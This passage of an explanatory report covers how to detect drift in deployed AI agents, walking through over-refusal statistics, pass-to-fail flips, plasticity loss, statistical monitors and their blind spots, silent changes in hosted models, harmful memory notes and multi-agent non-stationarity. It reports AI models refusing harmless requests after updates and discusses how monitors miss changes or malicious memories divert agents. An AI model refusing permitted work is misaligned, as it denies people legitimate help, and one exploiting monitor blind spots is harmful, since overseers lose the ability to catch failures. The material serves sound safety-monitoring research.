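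Comparing an updated model with the deployed version is the right way to find out what the update did, but the deployed version may itself be unsafe. Mistral-7B already carried out about half of the harmful requests before the updates. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained it to keep its word probabilities close to the original model's on a set of stored prompts, its attack success rate averaged 46.7% over three orders. This method prevented the decline in safety but left most of the original fault in place. A firm therefore needs to set an absolute safety limit as well as compare each update with the deployed version.

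Training on stored examples of refusals and of acceptable help cut the attack success rate to 1.0%, but Mistral then refused 66.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 13.0% originally. Scores on the work tasks were similar under both methods. The table therefore also needs a column for over-refusal, which neither the attack success rate nor the work scores measure.

### Cases that passed before and now fail

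An average can stay the same while the individual results change. Li and colleagues counted a scenario as passed if the car finished it without causing a collision, stayed on the road, drove in the right direction and made reasonable progress. PlanTF's backward transfer was almost unchanged across 576 comparisons between the moment of learning and the final version, but 116 passes had become failures and 117 failures had become passes.

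*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a "negative flip" as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that are negative flips. The change in the pass rate is the share of cases gained minus the share lost, so the pass rate can stay the same even when many cases are lost.

Suppose the invoice assistant makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 test invoices both before and after an update. Before the update, all 20 mistakes were on smudged scans, which the staff had learned to check by hand. The updated assistant reads those scans correctly but pays 20 invoices on which a fraudster has changed the supplier's bank account. The error rate is still 2%, but the new errors cost more and nobody is checking for them. A list of the 20 newly failed cases would show the firm what to check.

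Pass-to-fail counts can also be reassuring. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, applied them to almost 30 combinations of a language model and a further stage of training. They argue that remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Still, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, much less than earlier research suggested. Forgetting was greater on questions about culture and general knowledge. They also often found large gains in mathematics and logic.

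Some flips are due to chance. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will turn about 19% of its answers from right to wrong (¼ × ¾) when it retakes the test. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of lucky guesses. Refusals also vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision at least once on 32% of 876 harmful prompts over 20 runs with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is).

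If an unchanged model refuses a request 90% of the time, testing it once before an update and once after will show a false pass-to-fail change 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). Running each test five times and taking the majority result reduces this to under 1%. Evaluators can also test the old version twice to see how many results flip without any update. Retraining adds more randomness. Two PlanTF runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios, so not every lost pass is caused by the training method.

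The direction of the flips helps separate a real change from noise. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 prompts about biological research, with five trials per prompt. By majority vote, versions 4.5 and 4.6 made the same decision on every prompt. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had answered, and answered none that version 4.6 had refused. If the two versions were equally strict, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 23 going the same way would be about one in four million. McNemar's test is based on this reasoning and uses only the cases where two versions disagree.

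Of the 23 newly refused prompts, 21 were harmless, and the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. The refusal rate on prompts with potentially dangerous uses was already 100%, so a score for those prompts alone would have shown no change. The flips on PlanTF also went mostly in one direction. When Li and colleagues compared the final versions with the deployed planner over 12 runs, 146 passes had become failures and 56 failures had become passes.

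### When an agent can no longer learn

Every score in the table describes what an agent can do at the time of the test. An agent that has to follow new rules or unlearn a bad habit must still be able to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that neural networks can gradually lose this ability. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting because it affects new tasks rather than old ones.

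Researchers gave image-recognition networks a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score on new tasks meant the network was learning less well. The networks reached up to 88% correct on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse. A simulated walking robot lost the ability to learn even when its surroundings stayed the same. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt.

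Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the affected networks had become almost inactive. Resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step kept the networks able to learn. Penalising large weights also helped.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in rotation. After each full cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded it. At first, training on the other languages helped the models learn Vietnamese faster. Eventually models of every size learned it more slowly, though the effect was fairly small.

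Larger models trained for longer before they began to learn more slowly, but doubling a model's size delayed this slowdown by only about 77%. If this trend continues, a model with a billion parameters would begin to slow down after 1.8 trillion tokens of training. Commercial models are much larger, and it is uncertain how well the trend predicts their behaviour. The slowdown would not affect an agent that learns only through notes, because its weights stay the same.

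The safety concern is that an agent might become harder to correct. Retraining it out of an unsafe habit might take far more examples in the twelfth month than in the first. An evaluator could test for this as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese, by training a copy of the current agent on a payment rule it has never seen, counting the examples it needs, and then deleting the copy.

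## How can drift be detected while an agent is in use?

Probe sets and saved snapshots show how an agent has changed only when someone runs them. Between runs, the only evidence of change may be in the agent's ordinary traffic. A monitor is software that follows this traffic and raises an alarm when it looks different from before. Most of the statistical methods used in monitors come from older work on factory quality control and on prediction systems whose data change over time.

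### What each signal can reveal

A monitor can record an agent's inputs, its actions, and what people later learn about the results. A label is a later judgment of whether an action was right, such as an auditor's finding that the invoice assistant should not have paid a bill.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming requests | Input drift | A change in what counts as correct |
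| The agent's actions | Behavioural drift, if the inputs are stable | Whether the new actions are right |
| Labels | A rise in errors from any cause | The cause, and anything too recent to have a label |
| Incident reports | Failures that nobody planned to look for | Failures that nobody notices, and how common failures are |

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference between the first and third rows with a program that selects property news for a reader who wants to buy a flat. If the news site hires a new editor, the writing style changes, and a monitor can detect this from the articles themselves. If the reader buys a flat and starts looking for a holiday home, the same articles keep arriving but different ones are now relevant. This second change is concept drift, and it can be detected only from the reader's feedback.

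An alarm based only on inputs may also be unimportant because, like the input term in the drift bound, it does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

Gama and colleagues trace research on learning from changing data back to the 1980s. STAGGER (1986) updated its model one example at a time, while the FLORA programs of the 1990s learned from a sliding window of recent examples and discarded older ones. A short window lets the program adapt quickly but makes it less accurate when the data is stable. A long window improves accuracy on stable data but slows adaptation, so FLORA2 adjusted the window's length according to how well the model was performing. The same trade-off applies to later detectors, because a monitor that relies on very recent data reacts sooner but flags more noise as drift.

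### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. It adds up small excesses that would look unremarkable one at a time. Let xₜ be the number of errors in week t minus the usual number. The running total is

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − δ),

and the monitor raises an alarm when gₜ exceeds a threshold λ. The allowance δ is the excess that the firm is willing to ignore each week.

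Suppose auditors check 500 of the assistant's payments every week and usually find 10 errors. The firm sets δ to 2 and λ to 10.

| Week | Errors | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 |
| 5 | 16 | 7 |
| 6 | 17 | 12 |

The alarm goes off in week 6. An alarm set to go off only when a week's error count was more than three standard deviations above normal would have needed 20 errors in one week, so it would never have gone off.

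If the true rate has risen to 16 errors a week, the total grows by about 4 a week and passes 10 in roughly three weeks. Doubling λ to 20 makes false alarms much rarer but delays detection by another two or three weeks. If the rate has risen only to 12 errors a week, the allowance cancels the increase on average, and the alarm may take a very long time. Lowering δ would catch the smaller rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

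CUSUM requires the agent's usual error rate as an input. A variant called the Page–Hinkley test instead uses the average error rate observed so far, which is convenient for a new agent with no track record. But if a learning agent's errors increase slowly over many months, the average rises too and hides part of the increase.

### ADWIN, a window that adjusts itself

Bifet and Gavaldà designed the ADWIN detector so that users would not have to guess how fast their data would change (*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, 2007). ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, each between 0 and 1, and tries splitting it at different points into an older part and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by too much, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change.

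Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far averages stray by chance, determines how much is too much. With n₀ results in the older part, n₁ in the newer part, n in total and a permitted error probability of α, the limit is

ε = √[½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/α)].

(The formula printed in Gama and colleagues' survey gives a limit smaller by a factor of √2, which Hoeffding's inequality does not support.)

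With 1,000 payments in each part and α at 5%, ε is 0.11, so the error rate would have to rise by 11 percentage points to be detected. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% would take about 16,500 labelled payments in each part. A single planned comparison would need about 460 in each for an 80% chance of detecting the same rise. ε is so large because it allows for many possible cuts and for results as variable as coin tosses, whereas results with a 2% error rate vary much less. Versions of ADWIN that use the observed variance need fewer payments.

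ADWIN drops old data after it detects a change, which helps a program stay accurate but can mislead a safety monitor. If an assistant was tested in March and had become worse by September, ADWIN could compare October only with September and find the assistant stable. A firm that uses ADWIN should also compare new results with a fixed reference, such as the results from March.

### Fifty-two tests a year

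Suppose the firm instead runs an ordinary significance test every week on that week's payments. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

The firm should expect two or three of them. After investigating a few for nothing, staff may start to ignore the monitor.

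Repeatedly testing the same dataset as it grows causes a similar problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated an unchanging process and checked it with a standard confidence bound set to allow a 10% error rate. The false alarm rate stayed within 10% when they checked once at a chosen time, but soon exceeded it when they recomputed the bound as data arrived and counted an error at any point.

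*Who Drifted* (2026) found the same weakness in monitors for automated judges. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley test avoided these false alarms but missed a subtle shift towards leniency. A judge that has become stricter makes an unchanged agent appear to fail more often. A firm can check for this by having the judge rescore a fixed set of old answers and seeing whether the scores change.

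The traditional way to limit false alarms from repeated testing is to divide the permitted error rate among the tests. Each of the 52 tests would then use a significance level of about 0.1%, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm near 5% but makes every test less sensitive.

### How many labels a rare failure takes

Serious failures are usually rare, and detecting a change in a rare event takes a great deal of data. Suppose the assistant used to make a wrong payment 0.1% of the time and now does so 0.2% of the time. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the usual approximation is

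n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is 0.001 and p₁ is 0.002. This gives about 8,000 labelled payments, among which the firm would expect 16 failures instead of 8. Because these counts are so small, an exact calculation asks for slightly more, a little over 9,000.

If auditors label 200 payments a week, collecting 8,000 takes 40 weeks, during which the assistant makes wrong payments at twice the old rate. That total is enough only if the firm already knows the old rate. If the firm has to estimate it from a sample of the same size, it needs about 18,500 payments from each period. Splitting the allowed false-alarm probability among 52 weekly tests also requires more labels, about 18,000 each week to keep an 80% chance of detecting the change.

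Larger changes are much easier to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its detector is shorter when the average loss has risen more. Checking the riskiest payments first can also reveal problems sooner, but like using probes that are likely to trigger violations, it cannot show how common the problems are.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

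Some newer methods allow a firm to check its data as often as it likes. One way to understand them is as a bet. A bettor starts with €1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Whenever a payment is wrong, the stake doubles. Whenever it is right, the stake shrinks slightly, to 0.998/0.999 of its value. If the failure rate is exactly 0.1%, the bet is fair:

0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 1.

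A stake that evolves through such fair bets is a test martingale. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, caps the chance of the stake ever growing c-fold at 1/c. If the firm raises an alarm when the stake reaches €20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, provided the failure rate stays at or below 0.1%. This limit holds whether the firm checks the stake once a year or after every payment.

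After 8,000 payments, the stake is about €22 if 16 have failed, which is enough for an alarm, and 9 cents if 8 have failed. If the failure rate is 0.2% from the start, the alarm comes after 8,000 to 9,000 payments on average, so in this case continuous checking adds little delay compared with the single planned test.

But the size of the bet has to suit the change. At a failure rate of 0.14%, this stake tends to shrink, so the monitor may never raise an alarm about that smaller rise. Adaptive methods use past data to adjust their bets. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends the approach to free text, where the monitor has to learn what kind of shift to bet on.

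Another difficulty is that the stake shrinks during a long quiet period. After 50,000 payments at the old rate of 0.1%, it has typically fallen to less than a millionth of a euro. If the failure rate then doubles, it takes about 40,000 more payments just to win back the first euro. Monitors therefore often start new bets as they go along, much as CUSUM never lets its total fall below zero. This weakens the guarantee, which then limits how often false alarms occur on average but no longer limits the chance of ever having one.

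Confidence sequences express the same evidence as a range of plausible failure rates. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true failure rate when computed at one planned time. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. One can build it by running a separate bet against each possible failure rate and keeping the rates that the bets have not yet ruled out.

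### Tracking harm after release

Podkopaev and Ramdas used confidence sequences to build an alarm that ignores harmless shifts. The user first chooses a loss to track, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance for how much its average may rise. From a labelled sample collected before release, the monitor computes an upper bound U on the original average loss. As labels arrive after release, it keeps updating a lower bound Lₜ on the average loss so far. It raises an alarm when

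Lₜ > U + tolerance.

If the average loss has stayed within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a level the user sets in advance.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. They tried several distortions, including blurring and zigzag lines, but only moving the digits consistently raised the alarm, even though it looks like the mildest change to a person. A monitor that reacted to any visible change would have raised false alarms about the others.

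The method assumes a fixed predictor, a loss with known limits, and labels for at least some cases, though these may come late. The cases must be independent, but their distribution may drift. In the simulations, 1,000 labelled cases before release left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in the original loss. That is precise enough for digit recognition but far too imprecise to measure a failure rate of 0.1%.

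The version for drifting data tracks the average error rate since release, so earlier good results can hide a recent rise in errors. If the assistant's error rate is 2% for 40 weeks and 6% for the next four, the average is still under 2.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to avoid this by starting a new test at every time step, which again weakens the guarantee about false alarms.

### WATCH and the cause of an alarm

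*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that adapts to mild input drift and helps identify the cause of an alarm. The monitor scores how unusual each new case is, for instance by how far a prediction was from the truth, and ranks that score among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so clustered ranks are evidence of a change. The monitor measures this evidence by the winnings of a hypothetical bettor who bets that the ranks will cluster.

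On its own, this bet would also win when the inputs change harmlessly. WATCH therefore gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble current inputs. If a third of invoices are now Polish, it compares new results mainly with a similar mix of earlier ones. A second bettor looks only at the inputs, and the two together suggest a diagnosis:

- If only the input bettor wins, the inputs have shifted but the monitor has been able to adjust.
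- If both win, the inputs have shifted too far for the adjustment to work.
- If only the main bettor wins, the relation between inputs and correct outputs has probably changed, which is concept drift.

On three datasets, covering medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials, WATCH detected harmful concept drift after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test took 537, 603 and 803. However, WATCH tests for a change in the pattern of scores, whereas the slower test requires evidence that the chosen loss has risen.

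WATCH needs labels and a good estimate of how the input mix has changed. Its general theory also requires that new cases depend only on which cases came before, not on their order. Prinster and colleagues left this condition out of the first four versions of the paper and later found a counterexample with three observations. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments, because the condition holds automatically for the kind of data they test for.

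### When an agent affects its own inputs

Neither Podkopaev and Ramdas's test nor WATCH was designed for an agent that learns or changes its surroundings. If employees read invoices less carefully once the assistant stops asking for confirmation, one payment made without asking makes the next invoice riskier, so the cases are not independent. The order of events also matters, because a complaint before a run of careless payments has a different effect from a complaint after it. The guarantees proved for the two methods do not cover this situation as they stand.

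The simple bet remains valid in more cases. It is fair or worse as long as the chance that the next payment is wrong, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 0.1%. It does not matter whether the assistant has learned something or has influenced the invoice it is about to receive, so a firm can still monitor a fixed limit on failures. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends monitoring language models for changes in the distribution of a score given the past.

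When only the main bettor raises an alarm, WATCH attributes it to concept drift because the predictor it monitors is fixed. If the assistant has been learning, behavioural drift could produce the same pattern, so the alarm no longer identifies the cause. To tell the two apart, the firm can run the reference checkpoint on the same recent invoices, then score the checkpoint and the current assistant under both the old rules and the new ones.

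The agent can also affect the labels. Suppose employees used to catch 80% of wrong payments but now catch only 40%, because they have come to trust the assistant. If the true error rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the reported rate is 0.08% both before and after, so no statistical test on those reports can detect the change. Auditors can avoid this problem by choosing a random sample of payments and checking each one themselves. If they choose the sample only after the assistant has acted, it cannot behave differently on the payments they check.

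### Silent changes in hosted models

Many firms rent their model from a provider and reach it over the internet through an interface called an API. The provider can replace the model, compress it to save money, change its instructions or move it to different hardware without telling anyone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

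In an early and widely discussed 2023 study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. They initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it was not, so neither was much good at the task. The model's behaviour had changed, but the test gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

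Chen, Zaharia and Zou knew they were comparing two different versions. More recent tests check whether an interface that should be serving the same model still does. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of linguistic features in text generated at different times. This method needs a fair amount of text, while others need only a single token.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a model used through an API. The method sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when the model is the same, partly because servers process requests in varying batches, so the method averages them over several requests and measures the difference between two periods. It then shuffles the requests between the periods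 many times, recalculating the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has probably changed. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned log probabilities.

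Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed this requirement by looking for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens. If one token's internal score exceeds the other's by d, and no other token is close, a model running at temperature T picks it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

When two tokens' scores are tied, each token appears half the time. At a temperature of 0.01, a shift of only 0.02 in the difference between the scores raises one token's share to 88%. If that token had already led by 1, the same shift would have no visible effect. To find prompts that produce ties, the researchers try short random inputs three times each and keep those that produce different answers. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic makes exact ties fairly common, although in theory they should almost never happen. At least 73% of the 131 endpoints they searched had such a prompt.

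They then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, which occurred when the provider redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

These tests cannot show what changed or whether it affects safety. A new graphics chip might trigger an alert even though the assistant still pays exactly the same invoices. The tests also cover only the hosted model, so an agent whose notes have changed completely would pass. Because they cost little to run, they are most useful for signalling when someone should rerun the more expensive probe set.

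### Changed decisions and harmful memories

A firm that controls its own updates can compare decisions directly. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for consecutive versions t and t + 1 of a system:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)].

Here g(x) is the type of outcome a version produces for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests for which the two versions produce different types of outcome.

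Suppose that, on 1,000 probe invoices, an update makes the assistant pay 25 that it used to ask about and ask about 15 that it used to pay. D is 4%, although the share of invoices the assistant pays without asking has risen by only one percentage point. Abbas and colleagues stress that a changed outcome may be an improvement, so D identifies requests to inspect and does not count failures. D also misses changes within one type of outcome, such as when both versions pay an invoice but the new one sends the money to the wrong account.

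Chance can inflate D, as it can the count of lost passes, so the firm should also run the old version twice for comparison.

For agents with memory, a monitor can also look for the stored notes that are changing their behaviour. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, use "memory drift" for cases in which a misleading or malicious note diverts an agent from its task. A note's wording is a poor guide to its effect, since an alarming note may have none and a routine-looking one may cause the harm. A more reliable check is to return the agent to the moment before it acted, neutralise one note, and see whether it acts differently.

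Running these replays for every memory before every action would be far too slow for live use. Pan and colleagues instead run them in advance and use the results to train a smaller model, which estimates each memory's effect from information available before the agent acts. Because the replays change one memory at a time, they could miss harm that either of two memories would cause on its own, since removing just one would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

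## Why do agents that learn together make each other's test results go out of date?

An agent can start to fail more often even if nobody has changed its weights, notes or tools. Suppose the firm's suppliers begin using their own agents to send invoices and chase payments. If those agents learn which requests the invoice assistant accepts, the assistant can fail more often than it did when it was tested. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn in a shared environment, have worked on this problem since the 1990s.

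### The environment that one agent faces

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single agent observes a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). Under the standard assumption that these probabilities and rewards stay the same, the agent can learn which actions bring the most reward, and its score today is a fair estimate of its score tomorrow.

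A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, has several agents. They all act at once, the next state depends on everyone's actions, and each agent has its own reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a formula for what any one of them faces. Call that agent i, and let a₋ᵢ stand for the actions of all the others. With a superscript t added for time, the formula is

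Tᵢᵗ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢᵗ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

T is the true transition rule, which never changes, and π₋ᵢᵗ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that the other agents choose the combination of actions a₋ᵢ in state s at time t. If they choose independently, this probability is the product of their individual probabilities. The sum runs over every combination they could choose, so Tᵢᵗ is the true rule averaged over the others' current policies. Agent i's expected reward is averaged in the same way, so both averages can change whenever the others learn.

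Suppose the assistant asks a supplier's agent for a missing delivery note. The invoice becomes complete if the supplier's agent sends the note and stays incomplete if it stalls. In March the supplier's agent sends the note 90% of the time, so asking produces a complete invoice with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. By June it has learned that the firm often pays overdue invoices anyway, and it sends the note only half the time. The probability is now 0.5, although neither the assistant nor the true rule T has changed.

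If the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the usual tests apply. Garrido-Merchán notes that private memories complicate this. The memory of a supplier's agent is part of the state, but the assistant can't observe it. So even if the supplier's agent follows a fixed rule, it may treat two identical requests differently because of something in its memory.

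### Matching pennies

The smallest example is the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the opponent plays heads with probability q, a player who always chooses heads earns on average

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

A policy that wins an average of 0.6 a round against an opponent who plays heads 80% of the time will lose 0.6 a round if the opponent learns from its losses and plays heads only 20% of the time. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that an agent's expected return in a Markov game can change even if its policy and the objective environment both stay the same.

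In the drift bound, D would be zero here because the player's responses are identical. The input term would also be zero because the players observe nothing before they choose. For the player, this is concept drift, which shows up in its winnings but not in its inputs or actions.

In this game, choosing heads and tails with equal probability earns zero on average against any opponent, so this policy's score cannot go out of date. When both players use it, neither can gain by changing policy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. But a player who uses it also earns zero on average against an opponent who shows heads 80% of the time, even though another policy would do better.

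### Five ways to respond to a changing opponent

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning algorithms into five groups by how they deal with other agents that change: ignore, forget, respond to target opponents, learn opponent models, and theory of mind. It illustrates the groups with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

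An algorithm that ignores change assumes that its opponent follows a fixed policy. Against an opponent that cooperates at random 25% of the time, always defecting earns 2 a round and always cooperating earns 0.75, so the algorithm learns to defect. If the opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, defection is no longer the better policy. After the first round, constant defection earns only 1 a round, while constant cooperation would earn 3.

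Algorithms that forget replace older experience with recent experience, so they can track an opponent as long as the last few rounds help predict the next one. One of them, WoLF-PHC, adjusts its learning rate during play. Its designers intended it to converge when both players use it, but Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not hold against an opponent that behaves differently.

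Other algorithms prepare for particular opponents. A player might know that its opponent switches at random between tit-for-tat and two other strategies, and work out in advance how to handle each. If the opponent adopts a fourth strategy, the preparation is of limited use. Minimax-Q, also in this group, assumes that the opponent always tries to minimise the player's reward.

An algorithm that learns opponent models starts without such a list and builds a model from what the opponent does. It works out a good response and updates the model when the opponent changes. It can also keep old models in case the opponent returns to an earlier strategy. This approach works only if the opponent keeps each strategy long enough for the algorithm to learn it. It also doesn't allow for an opponent that is reasoning about the algorithm.

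Theory-of-mind algorithms do allow for that. They start from some basic strategies, compute the best response to those, then the best response to a mixture of both levels, and so on. Someone has to specify the basic strategies in advance, and the amount of computation can become large.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues list the groups in order of sophistication, but every group relies on an assumption about the other agents. An evaluator who tests an adaptive agent is partly testing whether that assumption holds for the other agents in the test. An assistant that copes well with suppliers whose agents change gradually may do badly with a supplier whose agent changes abruptly.

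If the evaluator knew a limit on how fast the other agents could change, the test result would be guaranteed to stay valid for some minimum time. Suppose the opponent's probability of playing heads in matching pennies can move by at most one percentage point a round. The score for always choosing heads can then fall by at most 0.02 a round, so a score of 0.6 cannot turn into a loss within 30 rounds. No such limit exists if a supplier can replace its agent's model overnight.

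### Why centralised training does not cover new partners

A developer who trains all the agents in a group can reduce the problem. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) describes a common method that gives each agent an actor, which chooses actions from the agent's own observations, and a critic, which estimates how good those actions are. During training, the critic receives the observations and actions of every agent.

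In matching pennies, a critic that receives both players' choices only has to learn that a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1. These scores stay the same however the players change, so the critic's estimates don't become outdated and the actor's training is steadier. In longer games this helps only partly, because the value of an action also depends on what all the agents will do later, and their policies are still changing.

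The developer can remove the critic after training, since the actor chooses the actions. But the actor chooses its coin without knowing the opponent's, so its score still depends on the opponent's current policy. If the assistant meets a supplier's agent that wasn't part of the training and that learns from their dealings, Tᵢᵗ starts to change again. So smooth training isn't evidence that the assistant will cope with new partners.

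Training against more varied partners helps somewhat. In self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself, and recent systems choose those copies at random from current and earlier versions. Papoudakis and colleagues report that this approach produced policies that generalised well in Go and in simulated physical contests. In another method, LOLA, an agent optimises its policy against the policy its opponent will have after the opponent's next learning step. LOLA agents learned to behave much like tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The method requires a good estimate of how the opponent learns, which a firm is unlikely to have for a supplier's agent.

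### Learners that never settle

Agents that learn together may never stop changing, so a firm can't rely on waiting for them to settle before it tests them. In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed this for fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the other's past moves. He found a game with three moves per player where the learners keep cycling through the same six outcomes.

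Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found less regular behaviour in rock–paper–scissors. Their players learn according to the replicator equation,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay].

Here xᵢ is the probability that the first player chooses move i, y is the list of the second player's probabilities, and A is the table of payoffs. (Ay)ᵢ is move i's average payoff against the second player's current policy, and x·Ay is the average payoff of the first player's whole policy. Moves that earn more than this average become more common. The second player learns by the same rule.

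When ties scored zero, the simulated probabilities kept circling in a regular pattern. The researchers then made each tie add 0.25 to one player's score and subtract 0.25 from the other's, so one player's gain was still the other's loss. From some starting points, the players now behaved chaotically, meaning tiny differences in starting point grew exponentially. At the fastest rate they measured in this version, a small difference doubled about every 14 units of the model's time. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that no one can tell beforehand which kind a given starting point will produce.

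Even so, each player's long-run average payoff was the same as at the Nash equilibrium, although payoffs on individual steps differed more from that average than they would at equilibrium. An average over a long enough period can therefore still describe these players well when the result of a short test no longer does.

A score can also stay flat while the agents' policies change. Garrido-Merchán had two players compete at rock–paper–scissors, both using multiplicative weights, a standard rule that favours moves with high accumulated payoffs. Over 2,000 steps, one player's probability of choosing rock drifted from 40% to 14%, and the pair moved steadily away from equilibrium. Because the two policies rotated together, one player's win rate against the other would have looked flat.

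In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) asked how common such behaviour is. They generated games with random payoffs and simulated players who favour actions that would have paid well in the past but gradually forget old results. In one set of runs, three players with partly opposed interests each had 20 possible actions. When the players forgot 10% of their accumulated experience at each step, their behaviour soon settled. At 3.8% it cycled, and at 1% it became chaotic.

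In the chaotic runs, the probability that a player would take a particular action varied over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰. If that action were harmful, an evaluator who tested at the wrong moment would almost certainly miss it in any practical number of trials.

Larger groups were less likely to settle. For games with very many actions and unrelated payoffs, Sanders and colleagues calculated that p players settle on a single outcome only if

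α/β > √(e(p − 1)),

where α is the rate of forgetting, β measures how strongly players respond to differences in payoff (adjusted for the number of actions), and e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten, so ten players have to forget about three times as fast relative to β. Real dealings between firms have more structure than random payoffs, and the simulations went no further than five players with four actions each, where the theory fitted less well. When the players' interests were aligned, slow forgetting typically led to one of several stable outcomes instead of chaos, and the starting point determined which.

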